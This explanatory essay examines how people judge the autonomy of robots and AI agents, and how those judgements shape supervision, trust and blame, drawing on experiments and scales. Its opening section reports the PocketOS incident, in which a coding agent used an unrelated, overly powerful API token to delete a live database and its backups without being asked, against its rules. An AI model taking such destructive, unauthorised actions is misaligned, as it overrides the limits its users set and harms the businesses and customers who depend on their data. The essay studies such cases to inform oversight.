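# Why human judgements of machine autonomy matter for oversight and responsibility

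## What it means to call a machine autonomous, and what follows from it

An autonomous machine is, roughly, one that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Robot vacuum cleaners, driverless cars and AI agents are all called autonomous. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code or sending messages, over several steps. People who use, supervise or regulate these machines, or who decide who was responsible after an accident, form a view of how far the machine acts on its own. That view can be wrong, and it affects how closely they watch the machine and whom they blame when it does harm.

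An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation and customer-record software for car rental firms, shows how serious the consequences of machine autonomy can be. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the company's live database was deleted by a coding agent, the programming tool Cursor running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software that customers don't use, when it hit a problem with a login credential. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post on X by the founder, Crane, describes what happened next. The agent searched for an API token, a digital key that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had made the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also gave full control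 over the company's data at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used it to delete a storage volume that held both the live database and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were.

Railway eventually recovered the data, but it was harder to settle who had deleted it. Crane wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative", but was mostly angry at Cursor and Railway. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, describing a "rogue customer AI" that held a token with full permissions. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's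 "autonomous decision". Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that many users on X thought PocketOS might be just as much to blame. Crane replied, in PC Gamer's *Here we go again*, that nobody blames a driver for paying for airbags that turn out not to exist. Crane did concede one mistake, keeping a production key on a company computer.

These people agree on nearly all the events, though they differ on whether Railway offered narrower tokens. Much of their disagreement comes from how they picture the agent. If it was a script that ran with too powerful a key, the deletion resembles a badly configured backup job, and the questions are who left the key there and who built an interface with no undo. If the agent itself came up with deletion as a way around an obstacle, the person who set it a routine task starts to look like a bystander.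 In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab uses both pictures within a few lines, writing that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step" and also calling it a "next word predictor machine".

An experiment suggests that how people picture a machine's autonomy affects how they assign blame. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people one of three versions of a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen hacking as the means, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI. The fall in the user's score can be explained without reference to autonomy,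 since ordering a crime is wrong and asking for money is not. The rise in the AI's score is harder to explain that way, because the AI carries out the same hacking in both versions. In the third version, the AI chose the goal as well as the means, and the scores were almost the same as in the second (49 for the user and 73 for the AI).

### Three senses of the word

In its plainest sense, "autonomous" means operating without supervision, as a robot vacuum does when it cleans a room while its owner is out. Most researchers also use the word this way. In *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024) reviewed 500 papers and found 235 that stated or implied a definition. Of those definitions, 178 were based on how little a human operator was involved. Another 238 of the 500 papers used the word as a label without explaining it.

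Selecting means or goals is different from acting without supervision. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot that wanders at random. It is fully unsupervised, but it has no goal and selects nothing in pursuit of one. In a drone swarm, by contrast, an operator stays closely involved while the drones do much goal-directed work themselves. Selecting means is also a weaker form of autonomy than selecting goals. A person gave the PocketOS agent its task, and the agent chose the step of deleting a volume.

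Philosophers usually use "autonomy" in a more demanding sense, to mean governing oneself by values one endorses. Kim and colleagues summarise a "hierarchical" account, in which a person has ordinary desires, such as wanting another slice of cake, and desires about those desires, such as wishing not to want the cake. An autonomous person can reflect on their ordinary desires and endorse or reject them. Kant set a stricter standard, requiring a will that follows the moral law rather than its own inclinations. Kim and colleagues judged that no current robot could be autonomous by Kant's standard.

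When Crane asked the PocketOS agent for an explanation, it produced a text that included the sentence "I violated every principle I was given". Much of the press called this a confession, but it is weak evidence that the agent endorsed those principles. As Live Science pointed out, such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and in the current conversation, and here the conversation was a demand for an explanation, made after the damage. Even taken at face value, the sentence refers to principles that someone had given the agent, which it could have had without endorsing them.

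Calling a machine autonomous can mean that nobody was supervising it or that it governs itself, and it is easy to confuse the two. Blame in the full sense seems to require something like self-government, which depends on what sort of thing the system is, not on how its supervision was staffed. Showing that nobody was supervising a machine is therefore not enough to show that the machine is to blame.

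### Degrees and dimensions

Robotics researchers often start from a definition that Beer and colleagues proposed in 2014. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan based on what it senses, and act on that environment with the intent of reaching a goal, without external control. The robot may create the goal or be given it. The definition therefore covers unsupervised operation and the choice of means, but not endorsed values.

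The phrase "the extent to which" makes autonomy a matter of degree, and each of the five components has its own degree. The PocketOS agent planned a step and carried it out with no external control during those nine seconds. But it understood its surroundings poorly. According to text it generated later, it had guessed that the volume belonged to the test environment. Anyone who wants a single number for its autonomy will have to decide how much weight to give each component.

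Single scales of autonomy are useful as long as one knows what they measure. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who does the planning and calls on the agent for help. At successive levels above that, the user is a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists two other ways of grading, by the agent's role and by how well it performs tasks. Grading by performance differs from the other two methods because a capable agent need not be independent. Feng and colleagues point out that a developer can require even a very capable agent to consult the user before every action.

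They also distinguish autonomy from what an agent's tools allow it to do. A program that runs all day unsupervised but can only call a calculator is highly autonomous and nearly harmless. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, likewise treat autonomy as one of four dimensions, alongside efficacy, goal complexity and generality. At PocketOS, the token let the agent do more without making it more independent. The disaster required both independence and access, and people who call the agent "rogue" are describing only its independence.

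Differences between these dimensions may also explain some contradictory findings. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which greater autonomy raised people's trust in a robot and another in which it lowered that trust. They suggest that the first study measured how little a human intervened and the second how sophisticated the robot's thinking seemed.

### Actual and perceived autonomy

Actual autonomy is how far a system selects its means or goals and acts without human direction or approval. Perceived autonomy is how far a person believes that it does so. Feng and colleagues use a third notion, the extent to which developers *design* an agent to operate without its user. The PocketOS case shows why actual autonomy can't be inferred from design. The agent's rules, as it later reproduced them, forbade destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for one, but it ran one without being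 asked.

People can overestimate or underestimate a robot's abilities, and small cues can shift their estimate. In *Toward RAPS*, Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues (2024) had 76 people play a game with a remote robot that collected resources for them. In some rounds the robot asked the player which resource to collect next, in others it proposed one and asked for a yes or no, and in others it announced its choice. Players rated its autonomy at 4.1, 4.4 and 4.9 respectively on a questionnaire scale from 1 to 7, although it was the same robot with the same abilities throughout. Some of the difference in ratings was accurate, because a player whom the robot consults does make more of the decisions. Kim and colleagues cite a clearer example, a study in which participants judged a robot more autonomous when it looked more human and came with a story about itself, neither of which changes what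 a robot does unaided.

### Who answers for what

"Responsible", like "autonomous", has several meanings. Causal responsibility means having brought an outcome about, whether or not one is at fault. The PocketOS agent was causally responsible for the loss of the database, and so were several people, since the database would have survived if nobody had left the token on the computer or if Railway had required a confirmation. Blame is the judgement that someone is at fault. Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying compensation. The three do not always go together. In Carro and Lagnado's story of the user who ordered the hacking, participants scored the AI at 62 for causing the loss but only 47 for blame. Causation still matters for liability, because a court will normally ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct before it imposes liability.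 An AI agent cannot pay compensation, so blaming it does not compensate anyone who was harmed. Some philosophers fear that such cases leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible.

A developer builds a system, a deployer puts it into service and a user gives it instructions. Here, Anthropic developed the model and Cursor developed the tool around it, while PocketOS was both deployer and user. Railway had none of these roles, but its interface did as much as anything to turn a bad guess into a lost database. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, calls autonomy "an engineered condition", meaning that someone picked the model, connected the tools and issued the credentials. That seems right in this case, however inventive the agent was.

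Human oversight consists of the arrangements that let a person, the overseer, monitor a system and correct, override or stop it. An overseer cannot do anything in nine seconds, so oversight at PocketOS would have required a barrier set up beforehand. Instead, the company had written rules in the agent's instructions, which Crane afterwards described as "advisory, not enforcing".

Mind perception, a notion close to perceived autonomy, is the attribution of mental capacities to something. Psychologists usually split it into agency (planning, self-control) and experience (feeling). The agency half overlaps with perceived autonomy, but people can perceive autonomy without perceiving a mind. Hardly anyone who leaves a robot vacuum to work alone thinks it has a mind, for example. Mind perception matters here because it appears to shift blame from people to machines. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024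 study by Joo in which people who saw more mind in an AI blamed it more and held the human involved less accountable.

### From judgement to cost

The case for caring about any of this outside psychology can be put in five steps.

1. People who use, supervise, regulate or judge AI systems form beliefs about how autonomous those systems are.
2. These beliefs can depart from the facts, in either direction.
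3. The beliefs change how much people trust a system, how closely they supervise it and whom they blame when it does harm.
4. Institutions rely on all three: on trust that matches how well the system performs, on overseers who stay alert, and on blame that reaches those at fault.
5. So errors in the beliefs have costs.

The first two steps are fairly safe. The third is an empirical claim that could hold for blame but not for supervision, or for people reading invented stories but not for people doing their jobs. One objection to the fourth is that institutions can correct lay impressions. A court can call experts and read the logs, and a company can require an approval step whatever its staff believe about the software. How much correction happens is uncertain. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causation often rest on common sense, and uncorrected impressions could affect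 those decisions. The conclusion also leaves open how much harm the errors do. Errors that are small, or that cancel out across many people, might not justify a policy.

If the argument is right, the two kinds of error should leave different traces.

| Error | Expected effect on supervision | Expected effect on blame |
|---|---|---|
| Over-attribution: people think the system more autonomous than it is | They leave it alone for too long | Too much goes to the machine, too little to the people who built, deployed or instructed it |
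| Under-attribution: people think the system less autonomous than it is | They check routine steps needlessly, or fail to guard against steps nobody asked for | Too much goes to the nearest person, who may have had little control |

The blame column is more straightforward than the supervision column. The over-attribution entry for supervision extends a point in *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, that workers can neglect a more autonomous robot for longer. Workers who overestimate a robot's autonomy will presumably neglect it for longer than they should. But this assumes that people who think a system is independent also think it is competent. Someone who thinks an independent system is wilful may watch it more closely.

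Under-attribution also has two opposing effects, and PocketOS looks like an example of the more dangerous one. A company that expects its coding agent to stay within its task has little reason to search its own files for stray keys. "I thought we were protected," Crane told ABC News in the interview that Leib reports.

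## How people decide that a machine is autonomous

To tell whether people misjudge a machine's autonomy, researchers first have to find out how autonomous people think it is. They mostly do this by asking, and the answers depend a good deal on the question.

### Measuring the impression

Harbers, Peeters and Neerincx (2017), in *Perceived Autonomy of Robots*, had firefighters rate search and rescue robots in a range of shapes and situations. The firefighters tended to give higher ratings to robots that disobeyed, had more complex tasks or worked further from their operator. As Sousa Silva and colleagues point out, these ratings came from a single question, "How autonomous do you consider this system?" An average of the answers would be hard to interpret, because one firefighter could be judging how long the operator can leave the robot alone and another how clever it seems.

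In 2024, Sousa Silva and colleagues designed the Robot Autonomy Perception Scale (RAPS) to avoid this problem. It consists of 15 statements about a robot, three for each component of Beer's definition of autonomy. Respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7, and the average is the robot's score. Players filled it in after the resource-collecting game, and rated the robot as less autonomous when it asked them what to collect than when it announced its own choice.

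The robot in that game was using performative autonomy, which means acting less independent than it is. Roy and Williams (2024) give the example of a robot that asks for advice it does not need. The aim is to keep a human teammate aware of what is going on in settings such as search and rescue, where losing track can be dangerous.

The table gives one statement from each component of the scale and shows what happened to that component's ratings when the robot asked instead of announcing. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the robot's manner affected the ratings than if it did not.

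| Component | Sample statement | Effect of asking |
|---|---|---|
| Sense | "The robot is able to detect variations in its surroundings." | None found |
| Plan | "The robot is able to establish a course of action." | Lower ratings (Bayes factor 11) |
| Act | "The robot is able to carry out its own actions." | Lower ratings (89) |
| Goal | "The robot is capable of setting goals for itself." | None found |
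| Control | "The robot can operate without the direct intervention of humans." | Lower ratings (11 million) |

The fall in the control ratings is mostly accurate, but the falls in planning and acting are harder to justify. Those statements are about what the robot is *able* to do, and it could establish a course of action equally well in every game. Players seem to have taken a question as a sign of inability, though they may have assumed that the robot ran different software in each game.

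Sousa Silva and colleagues call their validation of the scale preliminary. Answers to the 15 statements were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha was 0.93). This supports adding them into one score, but it doesn't show that the scale measures five separate things, which they leave for later work to test. They also suspect that the goal statements need rewriting, because they had expected asking to lower those ratings too, and it didn't.

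Some further support comes from *Evaluating Robotic Performative Autonomy in Collaborative Contexts Impacted by Latency* (Sousa Silva, Smith and colleagues, 2025), the full account of the experiment. The players had also rated the robot's intelligence and trustworthiness, and neither rating depended on whether the robot asked, so RAPS was measuring something other than a generally good opinion of it. But the paper covers the same 76 people, all recruited at one American engineering university, so it is not a second test of the scale. Nobody appears to have published a full validation since.

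*Collabor-Action!* (2025) cites earlier work in which performative autonomy made people more aware of their situation without adding much to their workload. In the paper's own 76-person experiment, however, awareness stayed the same and workload rose, from 41 out of 100 when the robot announced its choices to 46 when it asked open questions. Bezerra, Smith and colleagues suggest that their robot may have spoken too often, every 50 seconds instead of every 100.

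Other scales have similar names but measure different things. The "Perceived Autonomy Scale" in *SHRIMP* (2026), a paper on correcting robots' task plans, measures the *user's* autonomy, with statements such as "The system let me do things my own way," so an obedient robot could score very well on it. Trafton and colleagues' measure of perceived agency, which appears in the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (2024), concerns whether an entity's thoughts and feelings drive its actions more than its environment does. Its items include "wanted to perform these actions". People could reasonably rate a robot vacuum high on operating without human intervention but low on wanting to perform its actions.

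### What people infer from sentience

Most people who form a view of an AI system have read or heard a description of it, which may not mention autonomy. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) studied what people infer when an AI is described as sentient, meaning able to sense and feel. In a pilot study, they asked Americans to rank the capacities that go with "autonomy" and "sentience". For autonomy, people chose free will, self-control and changing one's own goals, which is closer to what philosophers mean by the word than to what roboticists mean. People also associated free will with sentience.

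The researchers then ran four preregistered vignette experiments with 2,702 participants in total. In these experiments, participants read a short invented case with randomly varied details and gave judgements about it. The case concerned Corion, an artificial assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion turned itself on when a breeze cooled the room, and gave up its calculations to read about wind and heat. In the non-autonomous version, it stayed off until someone turned it on. In the sentient version, Corion felt intense pleasure at the breeze, and in the non-sentient version it felt nothing.

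One experiment varied only whether Corion was described as autonomous, and another varied only whether it was described as sentient. People who read that Corion was autonomous rated its autonomy much higher than people who read that it was not (75 against 12 out of 100). Each description also changed ratings of the trait it did not mention. Describing Corion as sentient raised its perceived autonomy by about 37 points (1.64 standard deviations), and describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience by about 30 points (1.30 standard deviations).

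In the other two experiments, every participant read about both capacities, in one of four combinations. Describing a machine as sentient still raised its perceived autonomy more than describing it as autonomous raised its perceived sentience, but both effects were much smaller, at roughly 0.4 and 0.25 standard deviations. Much of the inference from sentience to autonomy therefore seems to be guesswork, which people rely on less once they are told what the machine does unaided. ChatGPT's release may also have changed how people read such stories between the earlier experiments and the later ones. Companion apps that express emotion but don't explain what they do on their own leave users with a lot to guess.

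Describing an AI as autonomous also made people feel more threatened by AI in general, and did so more reliably than describing it as sentient. The effect was small but appeared in all three experiments that varied autonomy. It was 0.28 standard deviations in the first and about 0.1 in the largest. Sentience raised perceived threat only when the description did not mention autonomy. Pauketat and colleagues suggest that sentient machines alarm people because people assume they are also autonomous, which would explain this pattern.

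The researchers asked about support for bans, including "a global ban on the development of AI-enhanced humans", and autonomy had no detectable effect on the answers in any experiment. Sentience increased support for bans in one experiment, reduced it in another and made no difference in the last. The autonomy result is weaker evidence than it seems that perceived autonomy doesn't affect people's political views. Perceived threat and support for bans were correlated at about 0.5, so when autonomy raised perceived threat by 0.28 standard deviations in one experiment, we would expect support to rise by about 0.14. The observed rise was 0.12, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Someone who worries about an independent assistant might also have no particular view on AI-enhanced humans.

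### People who built the machine themselves

*A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that explaining how a machine works makes people less likely to overestimate its autonomy. It reports interviews with ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions, using general-purpose language models with added memory, tools and timers.

One of them, P10, had set up a timer that woke her companion at intervals and let it choose something to do. She had once mentioned in passing that she regretted not attending a certain school. After one scheduled wake-up, the companion looked up the school's website, and she was very moved. The interviewer asked whether knowing that a program had triggered this would change her feelings. She said it would not, because "waking him up was programmed" but he had decided for himself what to do next.

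P10 was at least partly right, because nobody had told the companion to look up the school, and choosing one's own means or goals is part of actual autonomy. Feng, Xiao and Shen found the same arrangement in the code and instructions of twelve open-source agents and components. In a companion called pulse, for instance, a timer wakes the model and offers it a choice of exploring, creating something, contacting the user or resting. They conclude that people perceive autonomy where the configuration leaves a choice to the model. Learning about the timer can't correct that perception, because the model still makes the choice.

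P10 also believed that the school "mattered so much to him". Knowing how language models produce text might be relevant to that belief, though knowing about timers is not. But six of the ten participants had no programming experience before they started, and building a companion does not necessarily teach someone much about the model inside it.

Other participants already held accurate beliefs, but these did little to change their experience. P1 said that AI is not conscious now, but that hers felt "like a being with a soul and consciousness". Such feelings influenced how people set up their companions. P10 went to great trouble to connect an email account so that her companion could write to pen pals without her reading the letters. P3 followed her companion's "strong suggestion" to delete many of the standing instructions she had written for it.

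The user may also supply much of what makes a companion seem perceptive. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), a participant who had told a chatbot about their mother's cancer thought it was "really good at figuring out points of view". The study's main conclusion is that the user and chatbot together create the chatbot's apparent agency. Similarly, P10's companion could look up the school only because P10 had mentioned it.

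The interviews by Feng, Xiao and Shen show that people can understand how a companion works and still have the impression that it is independent, but not how often technical knowledge dispels that impression. They are therefore not evidence that such knowledge is useless. The study recruited people whose social media posts described a sustained relationship with a companion they had customised, so anyone who had built one, seen how it worked and lost interest would have been unlikely to take part. All ten participants were women aged 19 to 37, and nine described their companions as romantic partners. Measuring how often knowledge dispels the impression would require an experiment that explained the mechanism to some users and not others.

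The same coexistence may also appear outside romance. *Initial Validation of the Teleoperator-Avatar Robot Interaction Scale (TARX)* (2026) reports a laboratory study in which people steered a robotic arm by remote control. "Anthropomorphic autonomy" was one of four dimensions of their experience, even though they were doing the steering. This shows only that operators' answers about anthropomorphic autonomy varied together, and those answers may all have been low.

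Together, the interviews and the Corion experiments suggest that the kind of information people have about a machine affects how autonomous they think it is. Participants who read that Corion "does not act independently from others" rated its autonomy low, whether or not it had feelings. The companion users knew about a mechanism that still left room for real choices. Readers of a short story also have much less reason to hold on to an impression than people who are in love.

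### Which cues carry information

A cue is evidence of autonomy only if it occurs more often in autonomous machines than in others. For example, a friendly unprompted message is not evidence either way if timers produce such messages as often as freely choosing agents do. The cues below are ordered roughly from least to most informative.

| Cue | Information about actual autonomy | What to check instead |
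|---|---|---|
| Appearance: a human-like body, a face, a life story | Almost none | What the machine does when nobody is directing it |
| Unpredictability: surprising or disobedient behaviour | Little, since faults and random numbers also produce it | Whether the surprising step served a goal |
| Wording: labels, product names, descriptions | Varies with who wrote it and why | Whether it lists particular things the machine does unaided |
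| Initiative: acting without a prompt | Some: nobody gave an instruction at that moment | What triggered the action, and what the alternatives were |
| Interface: questions, approval buttons, activity logs | A good deal, if the software enforces it | Whether the machine can go ahead without an answer |

Appearance strongly affects how people treat machines. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) compared 11 features in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* and found that a human-like body was among those that did most to make harming an AI seem wrong. But an engineer can put the same software in a human-like body or a plain box, so a machine's appearance may not show how autonomous it is.

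Disobedience is harder to interpret. The firefighters who saw it as a sign of autonomy had a point, since a robot that disobeys an order is acting without human direction at that moment. But a robot with a broken radio also fails to follow orders. The difference is whether the robot then does something that makes sense for its task.

The words used to describe a machine need not match how it works. In *Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust*, Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues told 16 people that a humanoid robot was acting independently and 17 others that a person was controlling it. A person was controlling it in both cases. The only statistically significant difference on the questionnaires was that the first group rated the robot as more sincere, and with so few people and so many comparisons, this could be due to chance. The names of driver-assistance products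 and the label "robot" are also wording cues.

Users can easily overestimate a machine's initiative because they see its action but not what triggered it. Feng, Xiao and Shen examined dylan-heartbeat, a companion add-on that runs the model after a set period of silence. The program sends the model's output to the user's phone unless the model produces a particular marker. A message may therefore look like a decision to get in touch when it was sent only because the model didn't produce the marker.

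The same code inspection shows why interface cues need to be checked against the code. An assistant called Sentient holds its notifications during quiet hours because the program blocks them. Another, GAIA, is instructed to stop without notifying the user if a background run starts by mistake, but no code enforces the instruction. Both could stay quiet for months and look equally restrained. Like GAIA, the PocketOS agent had written instructions, in its case against destructive commands.

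### A script and a cautious agent

Two imaginary programs are harder to sort this way. One is a script that picks a random time each day and sends its user one of fifty stored greetings. The other is a coding agent that can work out how to rebuild a large program, but whose software makes it ask permission before every command.

Based on these cues, many people would call the script more autonomous than the agent, because it contacts them unprompted and at times nobody can predict. The agent keeps stopping to ask, and players in the robot game took that behaviour as a sign that a machine was less able to plan.

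They would be right that the script has as much of what Kim and colleagues call *operational* autonomy (freedom from a human operator) as a program can have. But it has none of what they call *intentional* autonomy (goal-directed involvement of its own), while the agent has a lot of intentional autonomy and very little operational autonomy. Which program is more autonomous overall depends on how someone weighs the two kinds.

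Existing scales don't settle the matter. At the highest level in *Defining AI Agents*, the user is an observer who can read the activity logs but can't change what the agent does. A user with no way to stop the script would be in the same position, but the script makes no decisions, while an agent at that level plans over long periods and makes all of them. RAPS has a similar problem within its control component, which includes both "The robot makes its own choices" and the statement about operating without human intervention. An accurate rater would agree with only the statement about intervention for the script and, if choosing steps counts as making choices, only the statement about choices for the agent. Averaging the two ratings would make the programs look alike.

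A machine's initiative and interface are evidence of whether a person is involved, but poor evidence of whether the machine is selecting anything. A better test of selection is to change the circumstances and see whether the machine's behaviour adapts. A script that sends greetings to a user's phone number will keep sending them after the number stops working, whereas an agent will propose a different command if one fails.

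The difference between the agent and the script also becomes obvious if someone removes the permission step, which may only take a change of settings. The agent will then choose and run commands without asking, while the script will still just send greetings.

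## How perceived autonomy changes trust and reliance

Whether people let an agent act without asking permission depends partly on how much they trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the individual is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is what the person then does, such as switching the machine on, taking its advice or leaving it to work unsupervised.

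Trust in a machine does not fully determine whether people rely on it. An operator may trust an automatic controller but not use it because setting it up takes longer than doing the job by hand, or distrust it but use it anyway because there is too much other work. Lee and See therefore place trust in the middle of a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes what people intend to do, and intentions shape behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Perceived autonomy is a belief, so it comes at the start. An experiment can therefore show that it changes people's attitudes without showing whether it changes their behaviour.

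### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much tend to rely on it when they shouldn't, which researchers call misuse. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew failed to intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust a machine too little tend not to use it, as happened with automatic controllers in some paper mills.

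A person's trust in a machine can be right on average and still be a poor guide to when to rely on it. Lee and See call trust low in *resolution* if it barely changes when the machine's capability changes a lot. They call it low in *specificity* if the person trusts the whole system when only some functions deserve it, or if their trust stays the same when conditions change. A coding agent might deserve a lot of trust for editing files and very little for deciding what to do about a faulty login credential. A user who trusts the agent equally with both tasks will trust it too little with the first, too much with the second, or both.

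People who are quick to trust automation can still have well-calibrated trust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment that used a questionnaire to measure people's complacency towards automation. In one condition, high scorers detected 53% of the automation's failures, while low scorers detected 19%. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation.

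Lee and See also sort the information that supports trust into three kinds. *Performance* is what the machine does and how reliably. *Process* is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and it has the same role that good intentions have in trust between people.

Autonomy is not on this list, and it differs from reliability, since a system can work alone and make mistakes constantly. Perceived autonomy must therefore affect trust through what people infer from it. They may infer that an unsupervised machine must be good at its job, as employers give more freedom to staff who have proved themselves. That raises trust on grounds of performance. Or they may infer that a machine that makes its own decisions could decide on something they don't want, which lowers trust on grounds of purpose. One person can draw both inferences about the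 same machine.

### Evidence that independence raises trust

The best-known experiment on this question dates from 2014, when hardly anyone had been in a self-driving car. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. The third group had the same car, but with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice that gave roughly the same explanations.

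After one six-minute course, participants answered questions about the car's mental abilities and how much they trusted it. On the next course another vehicle pulled out and hit them, in a crash designed to be unavoidable. The researchers measured how much each person's heart rate rose and had students rate from the videos how startled each person looked. They treated staying calm as a behavioural sign of trust. The table gives the differences between the cars in standard deviations.

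| Measure | Self-driving car compared with ordinary car | Iris compared with plain self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived mental abilities | 1.44 higher | 0.65 higher |
| Self-reported trust | 0.98 higher | No significant difference |
| Calm during the crash | No significant difference | 0.68 higher |

The large rise in self-reported trust can't be attributed to perceived autonomy alone, because the self-driving car also had more actual autonomy than the ordinary car. Participants rated, among other things, how confident they were that the car would drive the next course safely and how willing they were to give up control to it. Low ratings for the ordinary car were correct, since it can't drive itself.

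The comparison with Iris avoids this problem, because both cars drove themselves in the same way. People credited Iris with more mental abilities and stayed calmer when the crash happened. But the ratings of mental ability covered how smart the car was and how well it could anticipate events and plan a route, which is close to measuring competence. The result is therefore better evidence that people trust machines they think are capable than that they trust machines they think are independent. A friendly voice might also calm people without changing their beliefs about the car.

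Staying calm in a crash isn't reliance in Lee and See's sense either. The time participants spent looking away from the simulator came closest to measuring reliance. Participants in both self-driving cars looked away less than 3% of the time, which left almost no room for a difference between the cars to appear.

Researchers have since measured reliance more directly, by counting how often people take a machine's advice. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less*, Gall and Stanton (2024) had 31 people guide aircraft past a danger zone in a simple air-traffic game. An AI teammate recommended routes, which the player could accept, reject or ignore. Some teammates had a human face and a spoken greeting, while others had a machine-like picture. Each also wore stars that marked it as a junior, an equal or a superior. Players accepted more recommendations from the human-like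 teammates and from the junior ones, although every teammate had the same error rates (10% false positives and 10% false negatives).

Reliance can therefore change even when reliability stays the same. It is less clear whether perceived autonomy can cause such a change, because the experiment varied rank and appearance. If players thought they had less control over a superior, the preference for juniors is evidence against the idea that independence raises trust. But Gall and Stanton also cite a review of 24 studies of people working with AI teammates, which found that greater autonomy increased trust. Some of that increase could be justified if the more autonomous teammates were also better at the task.

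The experiment by Fallahi and colleagues isolates belief much better, because a person secretly controlled the robot throughout. It also measured what people did. When the robot asked to see an identity document, 13 of the 16 participants who thought it was independent agreed, as did 12 of the 17 who had been introduced to its operator. The robot also asked participants to give a cat water, and would recommend a clear liquid labelled "diluted cleaning solution". Thirteen of the 16 filled the bowl, as did 11 of the 17. Participants who had been introduced to the operator were more likely to accept the robot's help with a Sudoku puzzle (13 of 17, compared with 10 of 16).

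None of these differences was statistically significant. People who thought the robot was independent also gave it higher average ratings for capability (5.9 against 5.1) and reliability (5.6 against 5.1), but chance could easily explain those gaps too. With 33 participants, the experiment could detect only a very large effect.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because participants who knew about the operator saw that person check the robot before every task. When they followed the robot's instructions, they may have been trusting the operator. Making a machine seem less autonomous can shift people's attention to the human behind it, whom they may trust more or less than the machine.

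Perceptions can also be hard to change in a laboratory. In *Mind in the Machine*, Lefkeli, Akgun and colleagues (2018) had 49 students answer questions alongside a small robot that disagreed with them on seven of every ten. The researchers varied how capable of planning and acting the robot appeared, but the students' ratings of that capacity hardly differed. Many students had arrived with high expectations, and the 34 whom the researchers asked expected an average of 6.7 out of 10 for planning and acting, against 3.3 for sensing and feeling. When the researchers took these expectations into account, they found some sign that students deferred more on factual questions to a robot that acted capable but unfeeling. Because this analysis spread only 34 people over four versions of the robot, the finding is useful mainly as a lead for a larger study.

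Etemad-Sajadi, Soussan and Schöpfer (2022), in *How Ethical Issues Raised by Human–Robot Interaction*, studied people's intention to use a service robot, which falls between attitude and behaviour. They showed people a video of one and analysed answers from 341 viewers. The researchers had predicted that people would intend to use the robot more if they expected it to be more autonomous, but its social behaviour and whether it seemed safe and trustworthy mattered most.

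### Evidence that independence raises suspicion

Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, showed Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only follow commands. Viewers who heard that the robots were autonomous saw robots in general as a greater threat to jobs, resources and safety, and to what makes humans distinctive. They also had more negative attitudes towards robots and were more opposed to robotics research.

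The description of the autonomous robots combined working independently with being able to disobey. People could be happy with a machine that works alone and still dislike one that ignores an order to stop. Pauketat and colleagues described an assistant that acted on its own, and they also found that autonomy raised perceived threat, but not support for bans. The mention of disobedience may have made the robots in the video seem like something to oppose. Złotowski and colleagues asked about robots in general and about research, and someone could want less robotics research but still use a robot at work every day.

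*People Perceive More Phantom Costs From Autonomous Agents* (Lebrun, Bartneck and colleagues, November 2025) reports an experiment closer to an ordinary decision. It studied phantom costs, the hidden drawbacks that people imagine when an offer seems too generous. In earlier work, for example, people were less willing to take a cookie from a stranger who also offered them money to eat it.

In one study, 855 Americans imagined buying a used car worth about $30,000. The seller was either a man called Tim or a robot called Salesbot, and offered the car for either $29,900 or $5,000. In the autonomous version, the seller thought independently and set prices without consulting the manager. In the other, the seller had to clear the price with the manager. Participants decided whether to buy, then rated how far the seller was motivated by self-interest and whether the seller had a hidden agenda.

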